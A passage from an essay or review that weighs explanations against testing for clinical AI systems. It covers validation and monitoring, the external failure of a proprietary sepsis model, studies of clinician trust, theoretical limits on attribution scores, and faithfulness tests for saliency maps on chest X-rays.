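| Internal validation | Running the model on other past patients from the hospital that supplied its training data | Reliance on habits peculiar to that hospital |
| External validation | Running it on past patients from other hospitals | Patterns that treatment creates, if the other hospitals treat patients in the same way |
| Randomised trial | Giving the alert to some wards and not to others, then comparing how patients fare | Harm to a group too small to affect the total |
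| Monitoring | Comparing alerts with outcomes for as long as the system is in use | Rare faults, until enough patients have come through |

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would probably have passed both kinds of validation, since any hospital that sent asthmatics straight to intensive care would have recorded the same pattern. A randomised trial might have exposed the fault, but only after some asthmatics had gone home because of the model's rating. Researchers found it safely by reading rules and curves, which is a good reason to inspect a model before testing it on patients. Ghassemi's recommendation to use explanations for auditing allows this kind of inspection, which a policy of testing alone would rule out.

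Monitoring needs many patients to detect a rise in errors. Suppose a system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. After 100 patients, a hospital would expect about ten errors instead of five. But an unchanged system would make ten or more errors in about 3% of such batches, so a cautious hospital would want more data before acting. If the fault affects only septic patients on steroids, who make up one patient in 20, the hospital must treat 2,000 patients to see 100 of them. A nurse might notice the problem earlier, which is why Cinà and colleagues wanted users to help with monitoring.

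Afroogh and colleagues propose a wider programme with four parts. Scientific communities would set protocols for certifying systems; researchers would build firmer foundations for what AI can be said to know; designers would adapt systems to particular groups of users; and technical work on models' inner workings would continue without being presented to users as an explanation of the world. They sometimes treat verification as certifying a system in advance and sometimes as checking an output before relying on it. If the nurse had to check every output of the insulin pump, she would be redoing its calculations. Certifying the pump in advance would spare her that work but leave her with no check on the particular dose.

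The critics still favor transparency in some cases. When an algorithm allocates scarce dialysis machines, Babic and colleagues would use a readable model and accept some loss of accuracy, for much the same fairness reasons that Rueda's group gave for donor livers. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the system recommends. This resembles a counterfactual explanation that the clinician builds herself. It appeals to the critics because every answer is a real output of the model and comes with no claim about reasons.

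### Trust and stated accuracy

Telling clinicians how well a system performs will not help if they ignore the information. In a 2026 study, 275 Spanish professionals responded to short written scenarios. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on their trust, compared with only 0.10 for stated accuracy.

Critics of XAI can read this as confirming their fear, because an explanation apparently does more to gain people's trust than evidence that the system is usually right. But the result is also a problem for these critics, since hospital staff may distrust a thoroughly tested but opaque system and lose its benefit. The study doesn't show that the extra trust was deserved, or that participants would have rejected wrong advice. Participants also reported their trust after reading a scenario, which may not predict whether they would follow a recommendation when treating a real patient.

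The professionals questioned by Cadena-Yanez and colleagues ranked clinical validation above explainability, but people who sincerely hold that view may still respond more strongly to an explanation when they see one. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians rated one of three scenarios as less explainable than the others, but their trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

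An explanation may also convince people for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found that doctors based their trust on whether an explanation agreed with their own medical knowledge. The students in the study, who had no medical training, tended to look at a score for how faithfully the explanation described the model. The doctors' approach is natural for experts, but it would lead them to trust a bad model if its explanations sounded medically plausible.

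Patients seem more willing to accept evidence of performance. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026) reports on a survey in which accuracy outweighed every other attribute and FDA approval increased confidence. A clinician's involvement also raised the likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4%, which suggests that patients expect somebody to be checking the system.

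### When a validated system fails

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a program that scores patients' risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of the University of Michigan's hospital. The company had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found an AUC of 0.63. Random guessing would give 0.5. At the alert threshold they studied, the program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

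Hospitals were already using the program widely when this study appeared, so a developer's own figures are not enough. A model can do worse in a new hospital because the patients are different, staff order tests at different times, or researchers there define sepsis differently. Nobody can predict how much worse it will do without testing it there.

The case is still a better argument for testing than against it, because a count of outcomes exposed the fault and explanations at the bedside could hardly have done so. A doctor who received an alert might have seen a fast pulse and a fever listed as reasons, and found them sensible. Explanations accompany outputs, so they do little to help when a program fails to raise an alert, as happened with most of the patients this one missed.

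### The patient at hand

Even good local validation measures average accuracy. A hospital might test a dosing system on 1,000 of its own patients and find it right for 950. If 100 of the 1,000 were on steroids and the system was right for only 60 of them, it was right for 890 of the other 900. A doctor who knew only that the system was 95% accurate would trust it far too much for a patient on steroids and slightly too little for everyone else.

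One response is to show clinicians how confident the system is in each recommendation. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian and Asan (2025) tested this with 28 healthcare professionals making decisions about breast cancer. High confidence scores increased their trust, but also led them to rely on the system too much and made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores made them slower and more cautious. The scores also come from the model whose reliability is in question, and they can be high even when the recommendation is wrong.

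Results outside medicine are a little more encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw the predicted probability of an answer recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for people who read an explanation written by a language model. Those shown the probability also agreed less often with the AI's correct answers (75.8% compared with 84.2%). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of support.

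*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling clinicians how the system performed on past cases like the present one. It draws on a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, which the paper describes as the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Showing its record on similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants relied on the AI more appropriately but did not report understanding it any better, which fits the critics' view well.

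For the patient on steroids, the screen would show that the system was right for 60 of the last 100 patients like him. The doctor would know to check the dose, but not what is wrong with it. She would also need to look more closely at the patient or use the kind of evidence that Miller's evaluative AI provides.

The method depends on what counts as a similar case. If designers define similarity loosely, the measured accuracy will move closer to the average for all patients, but a strict definition will leave few cases. A system that was right for 18 of 20 similar patients has a measured accuracy of 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. With 180 right out of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%. The screen should therefore show the number of cases as well as the percentage. The software also matches patients using only recorded data, so a drug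 that nobody entered will not affect which patients it chooses.

Judging whether past advice was right can also be difficult. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the record may show a false alarm. A useful alert could then score poorly because doctors acted on it. Treatment distorted the records of asthmatics in the same way. Developers can reduce the problem by asking experts to review a sample of cases, or by collecting some evidence from wards where staff do not see the alerts.

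### Whether clinicians learn from outcomes

Clinicians may not learn when a system fails just by using it for long enough, so hospitals may still need such displays. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, most of whom did not notice that an AI classification was wrong when the outcomes contradicted it. This finding is at odds with Gurney and colleagues' suggestion that people learn how far to rely on a system through exposure to it rather than through explanation.

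The 105 physicians in the first experiment treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

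The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups. On average, the physicians were about right for the "low" group, at 51, but too optimistic for the "high" group, at 69.5. The "low" patients still fared worse, because each physician left about 13 of them untreated, compared with about three "high" patients. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so leaving ten more patients untreated meant about five fewer recoveries.

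In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the correct rating was 0. The physicians' average ratings were 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group.

The physicians' own choices help to explain the mistake. An average physician gave the useless drug to about 23 of the 30 "high" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. She gave it to 11 of the "low" patients and saw about eight recover. Anyone who remembers the successes will think that the drug works, and works better in the "high" group. To check, she would have to compare recovery rates with and without treatment, but because she acted on the label, she left only about seven "high" patients untreated and had little evidence against it.

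Real wards are harder in some ways, because outcomes arrive days later, often on another shift, and patients differ in dozens of respects. They may be easier in others, because clinicians have much more information than a label. The experiments gave participants no patient history, test results or information about whether anyone had validated the AI, and Vinas and colleagues think most participants probably assumed it was sound. The physicians volunteered through an online survey platform and reported their own profession. No participant saw an explanation, so the results don't show whether one would have helped.

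These results count against leaving clinicians to work out a system's reliability from memory. In the study that Gurney's group describes, participants received the system's record on similar cases, whereas the physicians here had to assemble it themselves from 60 separate outcomes. A hospital that wants its staff to know where a system works should compile this record for them. The record should include patients for whom staff ignored the system's advice, because those cases supply the comparison that the physicians lacked.

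### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A tablet sold five years after a drug trial contains the same chemical as the one tested, but an AI model may not be the same after an update. If a developer releases a new version every three months and a trial takes two years, the results will apply to a version eight updates old. Hospitals could insist on a frozen version during the trial and beyond, but they would miss out on improvements. They could also run each update on a stored set of cases before installing it, which would catch some faults but would not show how staff respond to the new version.

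An AI model that is no longer updated can still become more or less accurate when a hospital installs a new laboratory machine, changes how nurses record breathing rates or treats a different mix of patients. Drugs can also act differently in older patients or those with poor kidney function, and regulators sometimes withdraw them when harm appears after approval. But new record-keeping software won't change how paracetamol works. AI systems depend more on their surroundings, so they need more monitoring after approval than most drugs do.

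Doctors also know a great deal about drugs whose mechanism they don't fully understand. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know exactly why it works, but she knows which blood level is dangerous, which other drugs raise it and which patients should not take it. That knowledge came from testing and experience, so it supports the critics' case for testing. But it also shows how much testing an AI system would need, because a single accuracy figure gives a doctor far less information than a drug's list of doses, interactions and warnings.

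The comparison with aspirin is weakest on the doctor's role, because hospitals expect clinicians to notice when an AI recommendation is wrong, while nobody expects them to predict which tablet will fail. If the critics are right that clinicians usually can't spot such errors from an explanation, a hospital can't count their oversight as a safeguard until a trial has measured how many errors they catch. The system may have to be safe enough without them, or its designers may have to restrict what it can do. The insulin pump works out a protocol for each patient, so no trial could cover every protocol it might produce. Researchers could test how it adapts, along with fixed limits on the insulin rate, and much of the patient's safety would then depend on those limits.

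## The case that a meaningful explanation is sometimes impossible

Critics who prefer testing say that explanations often fail to help. A more radical claim is that some decisions can never be explained in a way that is both true to the model and usable by a clinician. Afroogh and colleagues come close to this view when they call XAI's faults structural. If the claim is right, requiring a full explanation for every recommendation would effectively ban some systems, even if explanation methods improved.

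Four different arguments lead to this conclusion, and each covers different situations.

| Obstacle | Where it arises | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No shared concepts | The model responds to a pattern that medicine has no name for, or to a correlation when the clinician needs a cause | Models that use familiar measurements, when the question is only what the model did |
| No short description | The output depends on many inputs acting together | Short scoring systems, and patients for whom one or two findings settle the output |
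| No time | The action is due before anyone could read and check an explanation | Decisions that can wait a few minutes, and reviews afterwards |
| A formal limit on attribution | A clinician uses scores such as SHAP's to judge how the output would change if an input changed | Other questions, and other ways of answering this one |

### Patterns without names

The CIEHF white paper points out that the usual post hoc explanation assumes software can turn low-level features of the data into something meaningful to people. Suppose a model trained on electrocardiograms has learned that a faint change in the shape of the trace, spread over several heartbeats, tends to precede cardiac arrest. A heat map could mark the right part of the trace, but that part would look ordinary to the cardiologist, who would have no word for what the model detected and no way to judge whether it matters.

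Afroogh and colleagues see the same problem in pathology. Pathologists explain a diagnosis using the form of the tissue and World Health Organization classifications. A saliency map shows them which parts of the image the model responded to but not why, so they supply their own reason. Afroogh and colleagues also doubt that people could always understand the correlations a model uses, even when they fully understand the process that produced the data. This is plausible for images and traces, but less so for a sepsis model that uses lactate and blood pressure, because the doctor already knows what those are.

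Even when all of a model's inputs have names, explaining its output may not tell the doctor the cause. For instance, the model might learn that poorer patients respond less well to a treatment. An explanation could report this accurately, but the doctor would want to know whether those patients start treatment later, miss doses or have other illnesses, since each calls for a different response. The model has learned only the correlation, so no account of its workings can supply the answer, though an attribution may suggest what to investigate. Afroogh and colleagues write that a causal explanation concerns what would change if somebody intervened, and that supporting one takes experiments or strong assumptions.

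### Teaching people what a model has found

A missing name is easier to remedy than a missing cause, because people can learn new concepts. The clearest demonstration involves AlphaZero, a chess program that reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without learning from human games. For *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers searched AlphaZero's internal workings for concepts without specifying them in advance. They kept a concept only if teaching it to another AI program showed that it carried useful information and a mathematical comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games indicated that it was new.

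Four of the world's best grandmasters then studied examples of these concepts for a fixed time. The researchers explained the examples by showing the players part of the program's search through possible moves. All four performed better afterwards.

The study had only four players, and practice may account for some of their improvement. Chess is also an easier test than medicine, because its rules never change and a strong program can judge a move at once. But the study shows that people can learn a concept from a machine through examples, even if nobody has a word for it.

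Researchers could collect electrocardiograms in which the pattern is strong and others in which it is absent, train cardiologists on them, and test whether the cardiologists recognise it in new patients. The researchers would also have to find out whether the pattern reflects heart disease or an artefact of one manufacturer's machine. This might take years, so it would not help a cardiologist treating a patient tonight. Once cardiologists have learned the pattern, however, an explanation can simply name it.

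If the cardiologists fail to learn the pattern, that won't prove it is beyond human understanding, because the examples may have been poor or the training too short. It is therefore hard to show that any particular concept is impossible to share, though a hospital may still have to assume that it is for now.

### Decisions too complex to summarise

The argument from complexity applies even if every input has a familiar name. Afroogh and colleagues call the problem the "deep-superficial paradox". A deep explanation follows the model's actual computation and overwhelms the reader, while a superficial one is easy to read because it leaves most of the computation out.

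Suppose a model with 25 inputs starts from a baseline of 0.10 and sounds an alert at 0.60. For one patient, the five largest contributions add 0.45 and the other 20 add a total of 0.07, which brings the score to 0.62. A screen that lists only the top five accounts for a score of 0.55, which is too low to trigger the alert. The alert depended on the 20 small contributions together, but no single one was decisive, because removing any one would lower the score by only about 0.0035. The screen could show "20 other factors" with a total of 0.07, which would be short and true, but the doctor could hardly check all 20.

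This model only adds its 25 inputs together. If the inputs also interact, any of the 300 possible pairs and 2,300 possible groups of three may have an effect of its own.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give this argument a mathematical form. They ask what someone who already knows the prediction learns from an explanation. A doctor could start with a list of every model the developer might have built and, on seeing the score of 0.62, cross off those that would have given this patient a different score. The explanation may let her cross off more. Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the remaining models are less complex as a set than those left by the score alone, using a standard measure of how well a set of models can fit random noise. A shorter list isn't enough, because the remaining models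 could still behave in almost any way for other patients.

Common methods fail this test if nobody knows anything more about the model. Gradient explanations, which report how steeply the output changes with each input, fail for smooth functions in general. Counterfactual explanations do too, but they pass if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. SHAP and Anchors fail for decision trees, which reach an output through a series of branching questions, but pass if the tree is known to be shallow.

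An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to hold for similar cases. The insulin pump might display a guarantee that its reason for raising the rate would be the same at any blood sugar between 22 and 28. The nurse would then know something about how the pump will behave over the next few minutes, not only about one reading.

Günther and colleagues suspect that these results reflect a general law that only simple models can have useful explanations of this kind for every case. They have proved versions of it for particular methods, but not for every possible explanation. The law would still allow a complex model to have simple reasons in some cases. For example, if a patient's potassium is so high that the alert would sound whatever the other results were, the potassium level alone fully explains the alert.

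### When a partial explanation is enough

A doctor may be satisfied with much less than the mathematical test set by Günther and colleagues requires. In the sepsis example, she learns what she needs to know about the alert when she finds out that it would not have sounded without another patient's lactate result. That explanation could easily fail the test, because she learns almost nothing from it about how the model treats other patients.

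The CIEHF white paper says that whether an explanation is sufficient depends on who wants it and in what circumstances. Even Afroogh and colleagues cite with approval the idea that users want an "actionable understanding", one sufficient for their purpose. This fits awkwardly with their argument about explanations that substitute a simpler model for the original. If the simpler model leaves something out, they argue, a third model must explain how the two are related, a fourth must explain the third, and so on without end. But this regress begins only if an explanation must be complete. A street map leaves out most of what is in a city, and drivers don't need a second map to explain it, though they do need to know what kinds of thing it omits.

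Partial explanations work best for claims that a clinician can check separately, for example that the pump's calculation included the steroid given at noon. They cannot show that no other factor mattered. A patient who has dropped down the waiting list for a liver may want to know whether his postcode had any influence, even indirectly, and a list of the five largest factors can't rule that out. The argument from complexity is therefore strongest where a patient is entitled to a complete answer, and in those cases it supports using a model simple enough to be explained in full.

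### Actions that cannot wait

Even a short, clear explanation can come too late to use. If a device has two seconds to respond to a failing heart rhythm, nobody can read the explanation, compare it with the patient's condition and object in time. Faster software would not help, because a person would still need longer than that to read and judge the explanation.

Clinicians can also lack the time to consider explanations because there are too many decisions. Suppose a patient has twelve infusions and each pump adjusts its rate every five minutes, making 144 changes an hour. If the nurse took 20 seconds to read and check the reason for each change, she would spend 48 minutes an hour on this. No single change would be urgent, but she could not check them all and still look after the patient.

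This argument rules out explanation only as a check before each action. Staff can still learn in advance when a pump will raise its rate and what limits it will stay within. They can also review its decisions afterwards, which may protect later patients, though not one already harmed. That review needs a reliable record. For systems in which several language models call one another and other software, Afroogh and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant logs, because the sequence of steps can differ between runs and a later reconstruction may be wrong.

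Designers can sometimes give clinicians more time to decide as well. The insulin pump that holds its rate at 4 while the nurse investigates allows an otherwise immediate decision to wait a few minutes. A supplier who says there is no time for an explanation should therefore show that the delay would harm the patient, and that the urgency doesn't come from the way the product works. Whatever the law says about time-critical software, a clinician doesn't have to choose an antibiotic in two seconds just because a program can.

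### A limit on attribution scores

The most exact of the four arguments concerns attribution scores, and it covers much less than explanation in general. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who looks at the scores for one patient and tries to work out how the model's output would change if one input changed. They prove that she may do no better than guess, under these conditions:

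- **The scores add up.** Their total equals the difference between this patient's output and the average output for a comparison group. Mathematicians call this completeness.
- **Separate effects get separate scores.** If the model simply adds together one curve for each input, each input's score depends only on its own curve. This is linearity.
- **The model is flexible.** Models of its type can behave in any of the ways she is trying to tell apart near this patient, and can also bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually can.
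- **The comparison group extends beyond the range she is asking about.** If the group is the training data, one patient outside that range is enough.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet the two conditions on scores. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the patient.

Suppose the doctor wants a rule for deciding, from the scores alone, whether a higher dose would raise the model's predicted risk. The rule has one probability of being right when a higher dose would raise it, and another when it would not. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee that these two probabilities add up to more than 1, which is the total a coin toss gives (0.5 plus 0.5).

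For example, two models predict a patient's risk of a complication from a single input, the dose of a drug. In the comparison group, half the patients take 5 mg and half take 15 mg. The patient takes 10 mg.

| Dose | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 mg | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 mg (this patient) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 11 mg | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 15 mg | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models have an average output of 0.2 for the comparison group and give this patient 0.7. The scores must add up to the difference, and the dose is the only input, so its score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in both models. If the dose rises to 11 mg, model A predicts a higher risk and model B a lower one. A doctor who saw the score of 0.5 and reduced the dose to 9 mg would lower the prediction in model A and raise it in model B. The score is correct in both models, but it compares this patient with people on 5 mg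 and 15 mg, while the doctor wants to know about 9 mg and 11 mg.

The score can also change even if the model's predictions at doses close to the patient's stay the same. If model A predicted a risk of 0.7 instead of 0.3 at 15 mg, and its predictions at 9, 10 and 11 mg did not change, the group's average would be 0.4 and the patient's score would drop to 0.3.

A score of zero can be just as misleading. If the risk in model A rises steadily between 5 mg and 9 mg, a patient on 5.8 mg has an output of 0.2, which equals the average, so the dose gets a score of zero even though one more milligram would raise the output by about 0.13. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that the scores alone could not establish this conclusion, though it may still be true.

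The theorem describes the worst case, and models trained on real data may behave better. However, Bilodeau's paper also reports failures outside the worst case. For one very simple family of formulas, the score had the wrong sign in at least a quarter of cases. In tests on eight ordinary datasets, none of them clinical, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing almost throughout, while LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data. A particular clinical model could still avoid the failure.

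*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to very simple functions. If a group of inputs is correlated, scores for individual inputs may be unable to represent what the function does, while a score for the whole group can. In the sepsis example, SHAP splits the combined effect of lactate and blood pressure between two bars, but a single score for the pair could show it.

### Asking the model directly

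The doctor can find out what the model predicts at 9 mg by running it at 9 mg. Two extra runs, at 9 mg and 11 mg, are enough to tell model A from model B. She could also look at the model's full curve, which is easy to read because the model has only one input. In this example the difficulty comes from reducing the curve to one number.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can answer some questions about a model, provided that its output cannot change faster than a known rate as the input changes. In one example, ten pixels on an X-ray may form a watermark, and the question is whether changing them by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs of the model would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

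The number of runs grows very quickly with the number of inputs. By the same formula, one input would need five runs, but 20 inputs would need about 200 million. These figures assume that only the limit on the model's rate of change is known, so a method designed for a particular model might need far fewer. Clinicians' questions also tend to involve one or two inputs at a time, and direct queries need the fewest runs in those cases.

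Direct queries have limits that more computing power won't remove. The doctor has to know what to ask, so queries are little use for a pattern she can't name. They also show what the model predicts at a different dose, not what that dose would do to the patient. Model B's predicted risk may fall at higher doses only because staff watched patients on those doses more closely, as with the asthmatics who had pneumonia.

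Bilodeau and colleagues write that "the goals of interpretability are not impossible to achieve", but that success may require new methods and stating the question exactly.

### Experts who cannot explain themselves

People who accept that some models have no usable explanation often add that some clinical judgments have none either. The intensive care nurse who told Sujan and colleagues that she can sometimes see that a day will end badly also said that treatment "isn't just numbers" and that what she sees "obviously can't be quantified". Hospitals still trust her judgment because of her training, her record and her colleagues' experience of working with her. Afroogh and colleagues use the same comparison to defend certifying AI systems by their performance, since professions already certify people whose minds nobody can inspect.

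The comparison shows that people must sometimes act on a judgement without a full explanation, since hospitals could not function otherwise. But it does not make the nurse and the model equivalent. A colleague can ask the nurse what worries her, and she may be able to say that the patient looks greyer than he did an hour ago. She shares a vocabulary with the colleague, and she can look at the patient again. Afroogh and colleagues themselves note that other people correct human errors through feedback that AI systems often lack.

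The nurse's remark also raises the question of what to do when her judgment conflicts with the pump's output and neither can be fully explained. Suppose the pump keeps lowering the insulin rate because the readings look good, while she is sure that the patient is getting worse. Comparing her track record with the pump's might help, but only if the hospital has documented hers as carefully. Looking for independent evidence, such as a fresh blood sample or a second nurse's opinion, would be safer. An unexplained worry is a good reason to check the patient but a much weaker reason to change his treatment without checking.

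### Limits of principle and limits of present methods

Some of these obstacles would remain however much XAI improved. If an output depends on hundreds of interactions, no brief account can include them all. If an action is due in two seconds, no display will give a person time to check the reasons first. If a model has learned only correlations, a faithful description of it will not identify causes. Any future attribution method meeting the conditions of Bilodeau's theorem will have the same limitation as SHAP.

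Each of these limits rules out only some kinds of explanation. A brief account can't completely explain a complex model, but on tables of clinical measurements a simpler model often predicts about as well. The limit on time applies only to checks made before an action. Experiments outside the model may find causes. The theorem covers one family of methods and one kind of question, which can often be answered by querying the model directly a few times.

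The lack of shared concepts depends most on current knowledge. Researchers may learn to extract more of what models have found and teach it to clinicians, but the evidence so far comes from four chess players, and some patterns may prove unteachable. Whether only simple models can have useful explanations for every case is also unsettled, because the proofs cover only certain methods.

A supplier who says its system cannot be explained should therefore have to say what the obstacle is. If the system relies on a pattern that has no name yet, the hospital can ask for research and limit the system's use in the meantime. If the model is too complex, the hospital can ask how much accuracy a simpler one would lose. If the system acts too quickly for anyone to read an explanation and stop a wrong action, the hospital needs fixed limits on what the system may do.

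## Whether explanations report what the model did

A doctor who reads that low blood pressure triggered an alert will check the blood pressure. If the alert depended on something else, she has checked the wrong thing and may feel falsely reassured. The case for explaining each output therefore depends on fidelity, often called faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation correctly reports what the model did. Both Rudin and Ghassemi's group doubt that clinicians can count on it, and researchers can test whether that doubt is justified.

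*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, sets a strict standard for saliency maps. A map should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. A radiologist can't check this by comparing the map with the scan, because she can't see the computation the map is supposed to describe. Researchers therefore change the model or its input and check whether the explanation changes as it should.

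### Scrambling the network and deleting the evidence

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed sanity checks for saliency maps. In the best known, researchers replace a network's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. This erases everything the network learned, so a map that hardly changes can't have been showing what it learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers randomise the layers step by step, starting with the deepest, and measure how closely each new map correlates with the original. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes another version, in which researchers randomise the labels on the training images. A network trained on those images can only fit noise, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

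Some saliency methods failed the test because their maps barely changed. Such a failure is easy to miss by eye, since a map can look sensible without containing any information about the model. An edge detector, for example, traces the outlines in a picture regardless of what the network does, and on a chest X-ray it would pick out the ribs and the border of the heart. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can change completely and still mark the wrong regions.

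Deletion tests are more demanding. Researchers check whether removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest changes the output more than removing those it ranks lowest. In the sepsis example, SHAP ranked blood pressure above lactate. Removing blood pressure lowers the score by 0.50 and removing lactate lowers it by 0.40, so the ranking passes.

Testing an explanation by removing parts of the input is harder with images, because the removed pixels have to be replaced with something. If researchers cover part of an X-ray with a black square, the output may change just because the network wasn't trained on images with black squares. Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by removing the highlighted pixels and retraining the network on what was left. They found that several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking of the pixels. However, the retrained network is different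 from the one the attribution methods were explaining.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) instead fills the gaps left by removed pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours. It removes between 1% and 20% of the breast, once starting with the most highlighted pixels and once with the least, and compares how far the network's score drops. An uninformative map scores zero on this comparison. The study also fills in the lesion and compares the effect with filling in patches of the same shape elsewhere, which tests whether the network used the lesion at all. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the results of deletion tests depend on the size of the pieces removed, what replaces them, and whether researchers track the network's confidence in its own prediction or in the correct answer.

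### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

The best-known tests in medicine compare saliency maps with the areas that experts mark. Arun and colleagues (2021) tested saliency methods on chest X-rays and similar images, and a number of the methods failed on localisation, robustness or repeatability. Saporta and colleagues (2022) had one group of radiologists outline findings on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and a second group mark the same findings as a human benchmark. The saliency maps matched the first group's outlines less closely than the second group's marks did.

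In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) reused the Stanford outlines with newly trained networks. On 520 findings, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, and 38.1% of the time for a transformer, a newer one. Radiologists achieved 88.8%. The results also depended heavily on the finding. The convolutional network's maps located an enlarged heart 96% of the time at the hospital that supplied the training data, but located thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time at two hospitals in Hanoi.

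These figures measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what an expert would expect, not fidelity, which is how well it matches what the model did. If a COVID-19 model relied on the letter "R", a perfectly faithful map would highlight the letter and miss the radiologist's outline, while a map that highlighted the lungs anyway would score well and hide the fault. A map can miss the outline because it misrepresents the model or because the model relied on the wrong part of the image. Comparing the map with the outline can't show which happened, but a deletion test can help.

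### A faithful map of a wrong answer

Chapagai and colleagues also asked whether the maps could warn of errors. They trained both networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions for each network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false, so the test included many errors for the maps to flag.

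The maps passed the randomisation test. When the researchers replaced the weights of the final layer, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones. The convolutional network's maps are even more closely linked to its output. Before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, the values on each map add up to the network's score for the finding, apart from fixed constants.

Even so, the maps hardly helped to detect errors. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For the convolutional network, the chest had about 1.6 times its share of the highlighting, whether the finding was right or wrong. At the training hospital, this measure ranked a correct finding above a false one 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 65% for the network's own confidence. In Hanoi, the figures were 62% and 69%. Adding the maps to an error detector based on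 confidence never raised its AUC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, it made the convolutional network's detector worse, because the maps' relation to correctness had reversed between hospitals.

Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. A faithful map will therefore highlight the chest in both cases. Their measure is crude, though, because it only checks whether the highlighting is inside the chest, while a radiologist might notice that a supposed nodule is the end of a rib. The study had no human readers, so it rules out this kind of automatic check but doesn't show what a radiologist could do with the same map.

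### When two methods disagree

The same study found that explanation methods often disagree. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP gave similar rankings of how concentrated the maps were on the chest, but LIME agreed only weakly with either. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed, but Grad-CAM differed from both.

The methods' results differ partly because they make different comparisons. LIME hid patches of the X-ray, SHAP compared it with 50 other X-rays, and Grad-CAM used the network's last layer of image features. LIME and SHAP gave different numbers in the sepsis example for a similar reason. Correct methods can even rank the same inputs differently.

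Suppose a model gives an ordinary patient, with a pulse of 80 and a temperature of 37°C, a risk of 0.10. A faster pulse raises the risk by up to 0.30, a maximum it reaches at 120. Each degree of fever adds 0.10. A patient with a pulse of 140 and a temperature of 38.5°C therefore has a risk of 0.55. A Shapley chart that uses the ordinary patient as its baseline attributes 0.30 of the increase to pulse and 0.15 to temperature, so it ranks pulse first. A method that measures the effect of small changes ranks temperature first and gives pulse a score of zero, because a pulse of 138 or 142 would produce the same risk.

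A nurse who suspects a faulty sensor needs the first answer, but if she wants to know which reading will move the score over the next hour, she needs the second. Few displays are labeled with the question they answer. Bilodeau's theorem concerns the mistake of using scores of the first kind to answer the second question. Some disagreements also arise because one of the methods is wrong about the model, which is a worse problem, and a clinician looking at two charts cannot tell whether this has happened.

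*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports a study in which 14 Australian intensive care clinicians, half doctors and half nurses, saw conflicting explanations from a prototype. The prototype gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient will set off the hospital's early warning system. The clinicians saw its correct predictions of deterioration for two patients, each with the top three factors according to two explanation methods. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm first, and the other left it out. For the second, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

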